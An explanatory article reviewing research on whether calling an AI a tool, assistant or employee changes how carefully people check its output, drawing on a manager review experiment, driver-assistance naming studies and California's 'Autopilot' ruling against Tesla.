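# Does calling an AI an assistant change how carefully people check its work?

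## What framing and careful oversight mean, and how they are measured

Human oversight of AI means having a person check an AI system's output, with the power to correct it, reject it or stop the system. Framing is how the work is presented to that person, including what the system is called, who is named as the author and how the output is laid out on the screen. Researchers study the two together because people may check the same work more or less closely depending on what they believe about its origin.

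In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) asked managers in finance and human resources to review software-written drafts that contained mistakes, such as a budget awaiting sign-off. Before reviewing, one group read that they had used an AI tool to prepare the draft. A second group read that it came from ALEX-3, an AI employee that had joined the team six months earlier as their direct report and appeared on the department's organisational chart. A third read that a human employee named Alex had written it. Because all three groups reviewed the same drafts, any difference beyond chance in the number of mistakes they caught comes from the description.

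### Roles, sources and screens

"Tool" and "employee" are role labels, which describe an AI's place in the work. A source label tells the reader only whether an AI or a person made something. ALEX-3 and Alex differ mostly in source, because they hold the same position on the same chart. The AI tool and ALEX-3 are both software, so they differ in role.

Neither contrast varies only one thing. In the tool text, managers read that they used the software themselves, while in the employee text they read that ALEX-3 did the drafting, along with a name, a reporting line and six months of service. A role label in this experiment is a short paragraph, so the results cannot show which sentence mattered.

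Research on source labels has produced mixed results. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* cites findings that people sometimes prefer a human forecast even when the algorithm is demonstrably more accurate, and that lay people sometimes follow advice more closely when they think an algorithm produced it.

Interface framing covers what the screen shows first, which option it selects by default, what warnings it carries and how human its wording sounds. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) varied only when participants saw the AI's verdict. The 48 participants, physicians and final-year medical students, classified heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the verdict before they judged a recording, and half saw it only after committing to their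 own judgement. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* deals with another form of interface framing, a notice that the system may be wrong.

The word "assistant" is harder to classify. *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), the registered plan for the manager experiment, uses it as a neutral term, with "an assistant" to be framed as an AI tool, a human employee or an AI employee. Other people would hear the word as a role label, and how they hear it depends on the alternative term it is compared with.

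The word "assistant" suggests something with a mind of its own more than "tool" does. In a study described in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), university students rated Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant above a computer and below themselves on both agency (roughly, the capacity to plan and act) and experience (the capacity to feel). These products also have names and voices, so the ratings do not isolate the effect of the word. Still, descriptions alone seem able to change such judgements. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) cites earlier work in which describing an AI as autonomous or sentient led people to see more of a mind in it.

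The word "assistant" suggests a lower position than "employee", because an employee answers for their own job and an assistant helps somebody else do theirs. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026) makes a similar distinction between two ways of using AI at work. In the first, assisting, workers take support from the system but apply their own judgement. In the second, delegating, they have it complete the task and hand over the responsibility too. If "assistant" makes people think of the first arrangement, they would probably still see checking as their job. This is a guess, because the paper's distinction is about how people use the software and doesn't cover what they call it.

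*What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) reports that researchers still dispute whether any AI deserves to be called a "teammate", and that critics think the language of collaboration hides the human labour behind these systems. The label is also not a measure of how well the person and the AI perform together.

Hardly any experiments compare "assistant" with another word and count the errors that reviewers catch. Most of the relevant evidence compares "tool" with "employee", or "AI" with "human", so applying it to "assistant" requires further argument.

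### Trust, reliance and oversight

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help when the outcome is uncertain, while reliance is the act of using what it produces. A manager relies on an AI's draft when its figures go into the final budget, however the manager feels about them. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that trust and reliance can diverge in either direction. Someone may strongly trust a system that happens to agree with them without ever having assessed its advice, and someone who distrusts a system may still have to use it.

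Reliance on an AI is appropriate when people accept its correct advice and reject its incorrect advice. Overreliance is accepting incorrect advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice. Researchers cannot distinguish these by counting how often people agree with the AI, because a person who worked out the answer alone and a person who copied it both agree.

Few studies measure the difference properly. Raees and Papangelis started from 729 search results and kept 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively. The participants in 20 of them were novices, so the results are a weak basis for conclusions about managers or doctors.

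Oversight requires more than good reliance. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose defining it as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output and intervene when necessary. The overseer must understand enough to see when action is needed and have enough control to take it. A manager who spots a wrong total in a budget but has no authority to send it back is not overseeing it.

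Gaube and colleagues also break monitoring into conditions. The relevant information has to be available, and the reviewer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. For the budget, the manager needs access to last year's ledger, has to spot the line that doesn't match it, and has to recognise that the mismatch is a mistake and not a planned cut. Calling the software an employee doesn't change the manager's access to the ledger, but it could well affect how hard the manager looks, or how charitably the manager explains a mismatch away. It could also affect whether the manager feels responsible enough to act, which Gaube and colleagues count among the conditions for intervening.

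Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) stress in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that assigning someone to oversee an AI does not by itself make the oversight reliable, even where rules such as the EU's AI Act require it.

A trust questionnaire measures only attitude, and the heart-sound experiment gives an idea of how far attitude can differ from behaviour. Schlicker and colleagues lowered their AI's accuracy in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. The average trust rating fell only slightly, from 3.40 to 3.03, even though participants overruled the AI more often than not in the last block. They still classified about 58% of those recordings correctly, and because every recording was either normal or abnormal and the AI was always wrong, each correct answer meant rejecting its verdict.

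Afterwards, 12.5% of them mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable, and 37.5% did so when asked directly about changes. The last block also paired sounds with the wrong images, so it is hard to say what made people notice. But the trust scores alone would not have shown most of what happened.

*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research in which people who trusted an automated system more also monitored it less effectively. But we can't reliably infer from a tendency across a group how closely a particular manager read a budget.

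Researchers can record checking effort directly. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), reviewers checked short financial briefs with a lookup tool that showed one line of a company's statement at a time. Nine lookups covered every line, and the server counted them. The reviewers were AI models, so the results are not direct evidence about people. But the method should transfer to people easily enough. A study could count the source figures a manager opens before signing, which would record checking in a way that no attitude scale does.

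### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias, an older term from research on automation, is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the standard definition from Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This leads to omission errors, in which people overlook a problem because the system failed to detect it, and commission errors, in which they get an answer wrong because they followed the system.

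The scheme developed around cockpit alarms and medical alerts, and it fits a drafted document a little loosely. A manager who passes a wrong total makes a commission error by following the software. Failing to notice that the draft leaves out a whole category of spending is closer to an omission error, and probably harder to avoid, because there is no figure on the page to doubt.

*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes complacency as requiring that a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than some proper rate, and that this laxity leads to failures of performance. The proper rate depends on how reliable the system is. Checking two figures in ten may be too little for an unreliable drafter but sensible for an excellent one, so low effort alone does not prove complacency.

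Complacency and automation bias overlap. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* treats both as failures of attention that tend to grow under heavy workload, and attributes automation bias to the appeal of whatever takes the least effort. A manager who stops opening the ledger is complacent if the budget needed closer checking. One who opens it, sees a discrepancy and still accepts the software's answer shows automation bias but little complacency.

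### Counting caught errors

To measure checking by its results, experimenters plant a known number of errors in a document and see which ones the reviewer flags. Three scores come out of this:

- Precision = correct flags ÷ all flags
- Recall = correct flags ÷ all errors present
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the budget contains 10 planted errors. The manager flags 6 places, 4 of which are real errors, and signs off on the budget with the other 6 errors still in it. Precision is 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67. Recall is 4 ÷ 10, or 0.40. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.50.

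Those numbers are realistic for experienced people. In the study by Wiles and colleagues, managers in the tool group averaged 0.70 for precision, 0.41 for recall and 0.48 for F1.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low when either one is low. A manager who flags every line of the budget reaches a recall of 1 but has low precision, and therefore a low F1. F1 also weighs precision and recall equally, although in a real budget a missed error will often do far more harm than an unnecessary query. For someone who cares mainly about safety, recall is the first measure to look at.

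### Looking less carefully, or objecting less readily

If a label lowers recall, managers who read "AI employee" might be examining the figures less closely. Or they might notice just as much but be less willing to object, as someone might hesitate to correct a colleague over a doubtful case. Training in how to check could help with the first problem but would do little for the second.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals in noise, separates these. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for errors in AI output. Sensitivity is how well a reviewer can tell errors from correct work. The criterion is how much evidence of an error the reviewer needs before reporting one. A reviewer with a stricter criterion makes fewer objections, both correct and mistaken.

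*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the formulas for a checking task. They need the hit rate H, the share of errors that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate FA, the share of correct items that the reviewer flags by mistake:

- Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(FA)
- Criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(FA)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and smaller proportions become negative. Proportions of exactly 0 or 1, which often occur when a document has only a few errors, would become infinite. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of errors before dividing, and to adjust the false-alarm rate the same way. A reviewer who catches none of 10 errors then has a hit rate of 0.5 ÷ 11, or about 0.05.

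A strict criterion for objecting can be reasonable. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a formula for the best threshold, in which the evidence a reviewer should require rises with the ratio of correct items to errors and falls as catching errors becomes more valuable relative to leaving correct work alone. With 90 correct lines, 10 wrong ones and equal stakes, a reviewer should object only when what they see is at least nine times as likely for a wrong line as for a right one. If catching errors matters nine times as much, it need only be equally likely for both.

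*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) adds that someone who works with an automated detector does best with two criteria, a looser one when the system raises an alert and a stricter one when it doesn't. A manager who believes that ALEX-3 rarely errs therefore has a sound reason to object less often, but that belief may be based only on a job title.

Precision and recall can help show what has changed. The table starts with the manager who caught 4 of 10 errors, and assumes that the budget also has 90 correct lines and that the manager wrongly flagged 2 of them. In each later row, recall has halved for a different reason. The figures come from the formulas without the correction for small counts, and fractional numbers of flags are averages over many such budgets.

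| What changes | Errors caught (of 10) | False alarms (of 90) | Recall | Precision | F1 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting point) | 4 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Stricter criterion, same sensitivity | 2 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Lower sensitivity, same criterion | 2 | 7 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Half of the budget unread | 2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

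A manager who has become reluctant to object flags only the lines they are most sure are bad, so precision rises. If the manager objects as readily as before but can no longer tell good lines from bad, precision falls sharply. Recall is the same in both cases, so a study that reports only recall cannot distinguish them. F1 is not much better, because it is almost identical for the reluctant manager and for the one who left half of the budget unread.

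Comparing precision is fair only if everyone reviews the same documents, because precision also falls when a document contains fewer errors. Few real documents divide neatly into 100 lines. In running text, nobody can count the correct items, so a false-alarm rate can't be calculated and precision is the best available substitute.

The measures are most likely to mislead when a manager leaves half the pages unread. On the pages they do read, this manager is as sharp and as ready to object as before, but the formulas give a lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion. Wiles and colleagues gave their managers 20 minutes for five documents, so some may never have reached the last one. An experimenter needs a record of what each person opened, and for how long, to distinguish skipped pages from pages read badly.

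## What a name leads people to believe about an AI

Most explanations of how a label could change checking start with what people believe about the AI. A manager who reads that ALEX-3 is an employee might conclude that it understands the budget, that it rarely gets budgets wrong, or that the totals are now partly its job. Any of these beliefs could lead the manager to check fewer lines of the ledger. But a label can change one belief without changing the others, so it matters which one an experiment measured.

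A label might also affect mind perception, the extent to which people attribute a mind to something, whether or not it has one. Its two dimensions, agency and experience, could affect checking in different ways. A reviewer who credits an AI with agency may assume that it has already checked its own calculations. One who credits it with feelings may find it a little awkward to object, and so not raise doubtful cases. Both are guesses about behaviour, and people's ratings of an AI's mind can't confirm either.

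### When the label does not take hold

A label has little effect if readers ignore it. Experimenters test for this with a manipulation check, usually by asking participants afterwards how they saw the thing described. Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues (2026) ran such a check on the labels "tool" and "teammate" in *Working With AI*, and it did not show that the labels changed how participants saw the AI.

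Participants in one study imagined a working day in recruitment or research with help from an AI. A short written scenario presented the AI as a tool to 81 people and as a teammate to 65. Most of the other 71 people in the final sample read about a human assistant instead. Participants then rated the AI on a scale from 1 (a tool) to 100 (a teammate). The average rating was 27.67 among those who had read about a tool and 30.60 among those who had read about a teammate.

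That difference could easily be due to chance. The study was fairly small, and its margin of error runs from a true gap of about 11 points in the expected direction to about 5 points in the other. But even an 11-point gap would leave the "teammate" much closer to the tool end of the scale, so both groups basically thought they were reading about a tool.

Hoffmann and colleagues offer several reasons. Their teammate text described communication and shared work but left out emotion, so the two versions may not have been different enough. Reading about a colleague is also a poor substitute for working with one. And people may already have firm ideas about what AI is, which a paragraph won't change. This last reason seems the most important for real workplaces, where someone who uses the software every day has much better evidence about it than its name.

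The same participants did report more team cohesion, a sense of belonging together, when they personally saw the AI as a teammate. The correlation was .80, so high that Hoffmann and colleagues wonder whether the two questionnaires measure the same thing. They also ran this analysis only after finding that the labels had little effect. The correlation doesn't show that a company could create cohesion by renaming its software.

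What an AI does may shape how people see its role more dependably than its name does. In the experiment in *Is it me or is it us*, participants saw a partly autonomous agent as more of a team member than one with no autonomy, but high autonomy had no further effect. Hoffmann and colleagues also cite Tokadlı and Dorneich (2022), in which an AI that gave cues about its actions inside the work environment seemed more like a teammate than one that ran separately on a screen.

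These experiments didn't directly test cases where an AI's label conflicts with its behaviour, so they can't show which would influence people's expectations more. Still, a firm that gives an agent wide freedom should probably not rely on telling staff it is only an assistant to keep their expectations low.

### Metaphors and technical terms

Earlier experiments gave more reason to think that descriptions matter. Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, varied the metaphor used to describe a chat agent. In the main study, 260 people used the agent to choose a holiday from Montreal to New York, Berlin or Paris. The agent was really a person typing, who didn't know which metaphor the participant had seen, so the quality of the help didn't depend on the description.

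The metaphors differed in warmth and competence, the two qualities that psychologists consider most basic to how people judge one another. For example, a toddler is warm but not competent, while a shrewd executive is competent but not warm. Assimilation theory predicts that a flattering description will improve people's opinion of the agent, because people see what they expect to see. Contrast theory predicts that it will lower it, because people judge the agent by the gap between what they expected and what they experienced.

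The results supported contrast theory for competence and assimilation theory for warmth. Participants found the agent more usable, and were more eager to adopt it and cooperate with it, when the metaphor had suggested low competence. They also talked for longer to an agent they expected to be warm. In a separate study, people who had not yet used the system were more interested in it when the metaphor suggested high competence, so a metaphor that attracts people may also disappoint them once they use the system.

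Calling an AI an expert may make reviewers harsher through contrast, but only if they notice that it has fallen short. A traveller can tell at once when a chat agent misses the point of a question, whereas a manager would have to check a plausible total in a budget to find out that it was wrong.

Khadpe and colleagues also discuss how a role implies limits. People expect an administrative assistant to know their calendar but not an obscure recipe. This example is an illustration, not a result, but it suggests that the word "assistant" could help with oversight. Someone who thinks of an AI as a scheduling assistant may check its legal advice more carefully, though a general-purpose "AI assistant" has no such obvious limit.

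Technical terms can matter too. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2022), Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues used different terms to describe automated decision systems to members of the public. The term affected how complex people thought the systems were and how much they trusted them. Unlike "assistant", these terms describe a kind of technology rather than a role. But an experiment on trust in "algorithms" may not give the same result as one on trust in "AI", so comparing such studies requires caution.

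Both experiments predate the widespread use of capable chatbots. Khadpe and colleagues needed hidden humans to produce fluent conversation, whereas people now interpret any description of an AI in light of their own experience with such systems. When Hoffmann and colleagues tested role labels more recently, they found no clear effect on the perceived role. Labels may weaken as people become familiar with AI, but the newer study can't establish this because it also used different words and asked different questions.

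### "Autopilot" and "Assist" in cars

Driver-assistance systems provide better evidence about the word "assist", because carmakers sell real products under such names. The driver also has to oversee the system. In a Level 2 system, the car controls its speed and steering under certain conditions, while the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment.

*What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a 2018 telephone survey of 2,005 US drivers. Each driver answered questions about two of five Level 2 systems and was told only their names. The five names were Autopilot, Traffic Jam Assist, Super Cruise, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPilot Assist, according to *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which ran the survey.

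In the survey, 48% said drivers could safely take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot, and no more than 33% said so for any other name. Autopilot also had the highest percentage for every other behaviour the survey covered, including texting and reading a book. Among those who considered Autopilot, 6% thought napping was safe, compared with 3% for the other systems.

These beliefs did not match how the cars worked. Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems that didn't warn drivers for taking their hands off the wheel, because it used a camera to check that they were looking ahead. But people were more willing to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot, which did warn them.

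The survey comes close to isolating the effect of a name, although some people may have recognised "Autopilot" and answered from what they had heard about Tesla. It offers less support for the idea that "assist" makes people careful. Three of the five names contain "Assist" or "Assistant", and Super Cruise contains neither. If the word had much effect by itself, answers about Super Cruise should have differed from answers about those three. Teoh found less variation among these four names than between them and Autopilot, so "Autopilot" seems to have raised expectations more than "Assistant" lowered them.

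### One car, two descriptions

In *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, Singer and Jenness (2020) studied what people do on the road, which a survey can't show. They had 90 drivers use Super Cruise in the same model of Cadillac, with the car's branding hidden, on a motorway near Washington, DC. Half of the training materials called the system AutonoDrive and emphasised what it could do, and the other half called it DriveAssist and emphasised its limits and the driver's responsibility.

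The name was only one of many differences between the AutonoDrive and DriveAssist versions. In the AutonoDrive guide, a smiling driver sat with her hands behind her head, while the DriveAssist driver kept hers in her lap near the wheel. The AutonoDrive video had a livelier narrator, who hurried through the limitations in a flat voice. Some participants learned from a demonstration drive instead, where the AutonoDrive demonstrator personally vouched for the system. Both versions gave the same essential safety information, and neither contained anything false. The experiment therefore shows the effect of the whole presentation and can't isolate the effect of the word "assist".

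After training, 88 of the 90 drivers correctly said that they could take their hands and feet off the controls but had to keep watching the road. Singer and Jenness described eight situations that might end in a collision, such as a deer walking towards the lane. In all eight, the AutonoDrive group was more confident than the other group that the car would avoid the collision by itself, although in most of them it probably would not have.

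People can therefore know that they must supervise a system and still expect too much of it. Similarly, a manager could easily accept that checking the budget is part of the job but doubt that it contains any errors.

The drivers then spent about half an hour on the road. Researchers coded their hands and feet from video of four two-minute stretches.

| Measure | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive |
|---|---|---|
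| Hands away from the wheel, first stretch | 61% of the time | 81% of the time |
| Hands away from the wheel, all four stretches | 77% of the time | 88% of the time |
| Feet away from the pedals, all four stretches | 54% of the time | 70% of the time |
| Knew after driving that the system does not respond to cars at the sides | 84% of drivers | 44% of drivers |
| Thought the name made the system sound more capable than it was | 11% of drivers | 42% of drivers |

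The differences in hand and foot position were statistically significant. Singer and Jenness treat these positions as signs of confidence, which seems right. The positions don't measure inattention, because the system allows drivers to let go of the wheel, and someone with both hands in their lap may be watching the road closely.

The last row of the table is harder to interpret. The AutonoDrive group overestimated the car even though many of them considered its name exaggerated, so Singer and Jenness suggest that branding may influence even people who recognize the exaggeration. But 58% of the group did not call the name exaggerated, and the group figures don't show whether the overestimates came mainly from them.

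Driving did not correct the mistaken beliefs. Afterwards, the groups differed on only three of the eight collision situations, mostly because the DriveAssist drivers had become more confident. The share of DriveAssist drivers who wrongly thought that the car definitely or probably would slow down for a tight curve if its set speed was too high rose from 27% before driving to 62% after. The trip had been smooth and rarely tested the system's limits, so they may have generalised from a good impression.

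Singer and Jenness summarise two relevant experiments by Beggiato and colleagues. In the first, 51 people read accurate, incomplete or incorrect descriptions of an adaptive cruise control and then used it on three simulated drives over six weeks. Their beliefs about the system gradually moved closer to the truth. In the second, 15 people drove a real car with such a system ten times. They tended to forget limitations they had read about but never encountered. Experience seems to correct a description only where people happen to test what it says. By the same reasoning, an employee who has used an "assistant" for months without noticing a mistake has learned little about the mistakes it makes.

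### Did the drivers pay less attention?

Singer and Jenness included one direct test of drivers' readiness. Near the end of the outward trip, the system reached the edge of its mapped area and handed back control without advance warning, flashing a red light and beeping. Of the drivers in this comparison, 58 took the wheel within four seconds and 15 took longer. The description had no statistically significant effect on whether drivers took longer than four seconds.

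The two groups may have differed in how quickly they took over the driving. In the AutonoDrive group, 23% took more than five seconds, compared with 6% of the DriveAssist group. But these percentages represent only a few drivers, and a researcher in the passenger seat often told slow drivers to take over, which shortened their times. Some drivers may also have waited for the researcher to react first. The test was too weak to show that the description made no difference.

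The type of training had a clearer effect. Drivers who had watched a demonstrator use the system on the road were the least likely to respond within four seconds, and they had kept their feet off the pedals the longest. Perhaps seeing the system work raised their confidence more than reading about it, which fits the evidence that an AI's behaviour shapes beliefs about its role.

Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018) found larger effects on attention in a German driving simulator, according to the summary by Singer and Jenness. They gave people introductory material meant to raise or lower their trust in a more advanced system, which drives the car in limited conditions and may ask the driver to take over. The high-trust group spent more time looking away from the road at another task. They were also less likely to step in when the car's driving may have been unsafe, slower to respond when it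 urgently handed back control, and more likely to crash.

This is the strongest evidence here that a description can weaken oversight itself, because an overseer's job is to step in when a system may be going wrong. It is weak evidence about names, however, because the experimenters designed the whole introduction to change trust, and a single word would probably do much less.

### California's case against Tesla

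Regulators have already acted on names, though that question remains unsettled. On December 16, 2025, the California Department of Motor Vehicles announced that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" in marketing was misleading and broke state law (California DMV, 2025, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*). The department, which had brought the case in November 2023, also objected to Tesla's statement that the system was designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". As in the AutonoDrive experiment, the name came with other claims about what the car could do.

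An administrative law judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days each. The DMV accepted the judge's findings but reduced the penalty, permanently staying the manufacturing suspension and giving Tesla 60 days to address its use of the name "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would take effect. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", which includes the driver's role in the product's name.

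The California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, published on February 17, 2026, confirmed that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California and would keep its licences. A week later, Konnath (2026) reported in *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser* that Tesla had asked a Los Angeles court to vacate the order. The lawsuit challenges the false advertising finding on both "Autopilot" and "FSD", according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*.

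A regulator can reasonably object to a misleading name without proving that it causes crashes, so the decision is not evidence that the new name makes anyone watch the road more closely. Testing that would require comparing drivers of the same car under the old and new names, and recording where they looked and when they intervened.

The evidence on office software has a similar gap. Nearly all of these studies measured what people believed about a system or intended to do with it. A manager could believe that ALEX-3 has more of a mind than a spreadsheet does and still check every line of its work. The researchers who observed behaviour in cars changed much more than a name, and none of them counted the mistakes that people caught in finished work.

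## Whether a role label changes how many errors reviewers catch

In the manager experiment by Wiles and colleagues, calling the drafter an AI employee instead of an AI tool made almost no difference overall to how many mistakes managers caught in finished work. But among managers whose companies already list AI agents on their organisational charts, those who read about an AI employee caught fewer mistakes. Press coverage has focused on this second result, which comes from only about 60 people per label. Someone should repeat the experiment before a company bases a policy on that result.

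### How the experiment worked

Wiles and colleagues recruited 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance through a firm that finds business professionals for research. All of them worked in the private sector and reviewed job descriptions or budgets at least once a quarter. In a first survey, they described how their companies present AI. They also checked a short document so the researchers could later adjust for differences in skill.

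About a week later, 857 of them returned for the main task. The researchers removed 44 who failed an attention check, which left 813. Of these, 261 read that they had used an AI tool, 274 read about the AI employee ALEX-3 and 278 read about the human employee Alex. Random assignment balanced the groups by field, how often people reviewed others' work and how often they used AI.

During the 20-minute review of five documents, managers could highlight, flag or comment on anything that looked wrong. HR managers received job descriptions and finance managers received budgets. Afterwards, both groups decided whether to ask for another reviewer. They also divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, the company's leadership and the AI system.

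### Almost no difference on average

The table shows the average under the tool label and how much each other label changed it, adjusted for differences between the groups. "Chart companies" are companies that list AI agents on an organisational or workflow chart.

| Measure | Managers | AI tool (average) | AI employee (change) | Human employee (change) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | All | 0.48 | −0.004 | +0.001 |
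| F1 | Chart companies | 0.44 | −0.069 | +0.052 |
| Recall | All | 0.41 | −0.004 | −0.001 |
| Recall | Chart companies | 0.37 | −0.071 | +0.053 |
| Precision | All | 0.70 | −0.026 | −0.001 |
| Precision | Chart companies | 0.70 | −0.077 | +0.021 |
| Asked for another review at their own risk | All | 46% | +3 points | −1 point |
| Asked for another review at their own risk | Chart companies | 50% | +22 points | −14 points |
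| Accountability kept by the manager | All | 59% | −2 points | −3 points |
| Accountability kept by the manager | Chart companies | 51% | −9 points | +6 points |

Across all managers, none of these differences is statistically significant, and the full sample is large enough to rule out a big effect. For F1, the margin of error for the AI employee label runs from a fall of about 0.04 to a rise of about 0.03, so the label could lower the average score by up to about 8%, but probably not more.

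Some people may not have taken in the description. When the researchers asked afterwards who had written the drafts, 76% of the tool group answered correctly, 13 points lower than the AI employee group. About a quarter of the tool group may therefore have reviewed the drafts with some other author in mind, which would shrink any difference between the groups.

But the labels did change other answers. Managers who read about ALEX-3 were 11 points more likely to say they would feel comfortable managing an AI employee, up from 58%. Those who read about Alex were 23 points more likely to favour letting such a drafter make at least some decisions without human intervention, up from a little over 40%. They would give a person more authority than software, although they had caught the same share of mistakes in the same documents.

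Managers missed many errors under every label, which is more worrying than any difference between labels. Under the tool label, they missed about 59% of the planted errors. Even in the chart companies, the AI employee label added less than one missed error for every ten planted, and managers were already missing six. These figures exclude the 100 people who didn't submit reviewed documents.

Participants had only four minutes per document, so managers at work may well do better. But if their results are similar, a company could probably catch more errors by giving reviewers more time or a checklist than by changing what it calls the software.

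### Companies with AI on the chart

In the first survey, 23% of managers reported that their company lists AI agents on an organisational or workflow chart. Wiles and colleagues give an invented example, a finance agent called Heath Ledger, which reads invoices, matches them to purchase orders and drafts a short approval memo for each. It has a job title and monthly performance reviews, but it can't release a payment until a human manager signs off. The underlying technology is often the same as in an AI tool that a person operates, but the company has given the agent a standing role, with its own tasks, access to data and perhaps some authority to act.

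For managers in these companies, the AI employee label lowered F1 by 0.069 from an average of 0.44, or 16%. They would catch about 37 of 100 errors under the tool label and about 30 under the AI employee label.

Wiles and colleagues argue that a job title for software means little in a company where nobody has seen software hold one. If the company already lists an AI agent on its org chart, "AI employee" describes something real, and managers already have an idea of how to treat its work.

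In *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles told Dunham (2026) that people regard what they write with a tool as their own work, like an email that goes out under their name, but regard an employee's draft as work they have delegated. According to Wiles, managers also tend to assume that the company wouldn't have given them a bad employee.

The AI employee label had no significant effect on managers' confidence in signing off in either kind of company, although the estimate for chart companies is too imprecise to rule out a modest rise. This counts against the idea that managers were relying on the company's judgement, which should have made them more confident in the drafts. The delegation explanation fits better, since these managers also assigned themselves less of the accountability.

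Experience might also explain the result. A manager whose company runs a well-tested invoice agent may have found few errors over months of checking its work. It would then be reasonable for the manager to check the next AI employee less closely, but this habit would lead them to miss errors in the experiment, where far more were planted than they were used to. Wiles and colleagues don't report how well the agents in these companies performed, so we can't tell from their data whether this explanation is right.

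The word "employee" alone can't explain the fall. Alex had the same six months on the team and the same place on the chart as ALEX-3, yet managers in the chart companies scored 0.052 higher with Alex than with the tool. That difference could be due to chance, but it shows no sign of a fall. Wiles and colleagues conclude that an AI employee has a hybrid position, in which managers delegate to it as they would to a person but don't check its work as they would a person's.

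### How much weight the subgroup can bear

If 23% of the 813 managers worked in chart companies, the subgroup contains about 187 people, or 62 per label. Only 713 of the 813 have accuracy scores, which reduces the subgroup to about 55 per label. The published standard errors imply that a manager's F1 score typically differs from the average by about 0.2. At that spread, a simple comparison of two groups of 55 would detect a true difference of 0.07 only a little over 40% of the time.

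When a small study finds a significant effect, its estimate tends to be too large, because a modest effect reaches significance only when chance enlarges the measured effect. Even if the label does weaken review in these companies, 16% is probably an overestimate.

The main statistical test compares the label's effect between the two kinds of company. The effect on F1 differs by −0.084 (standard error 0.039), with a wide plausible range of about −0.16 to −0.01. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time. The effect on precision differs by −0.065 (standard error 0.046), which is not significant. The evidence is stronger for requests for another review, where the effect differs by 25 points (standard error about 9).

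Wiles and colleagues also split the managers by daily AI use, by whether they worked in the technology industry and by company size, to check whether the chart was merely a sign of something else. None of these splits produced the same pattern, which supports their interpretation. But including the split by chart, they made four comparisons, which makes a chance result more likely. A simple correction multiplies each p-value by four, giving about 0.12 for F1 and under 0.02 for requests for another review, so only the second would count as significant.

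The correction would be too harsh if the team had planned the chart split from the start. Outsiders can't check this, because Bedard's public registration doesn't mention the split and the detailed analysis plan is not public. In a November 2026 blog post about a retitled version of the paper by Wiles and colleagues, Ragnar Heil writes that the chart split was not the primary split in the registered plan.

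Managers were randomly assigned a label to read, so the comparison between labels is fair within the subgroup, but they were not randomly assigned to work for chart companies. Those companies were larger, with 31% employing more than 10,000 people, compared with 17% of the others. Their respondents were also less senior, with 43% being managers below director level, compared with 30% elsewhere. The checks covered company size but not seniority, and less senior managers may be more willing to pass work upwards. The experiment therefore can't show that adding an agent to the chart would make a company's managers less careful.

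Some of the survey answers also seem inconsistent. Managers who reported AI agents on the chart were more likely to say that their company presents AI as a tool (76% against 56%), presents it as a teammate (51% against 24%) and discourages its use (18% against 9%). A large company can easily send mixed messages, but the same pattern would appear if some respondents tended to say yes regardless of the question. That tendency wouldn't create a difference between labels, but the possibility makes it less certain who belongs in the subgroup.

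The statistical model may also overstate the gap between the AI tool and the AI employee. To get a more precise estimate, Wiles and colleagues assumed that the human employee label has the same effect in both kinds of company. Their model therefore uses both the tool group and the human group to estimate how well managers in chart companies normally review. Those managers did rather better with the human label than with the tool label, so including the human group raises the baseline for judging the AI employee group.

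The raw averages also suggest that a direct comparison between the tool and AI employee groups would probably show a smaller fall than 0.069. Under the tool label, managers in chart companies scored 0.05 lower than managers elsewhere, while the model's estimate of the normal gap is 0.025.

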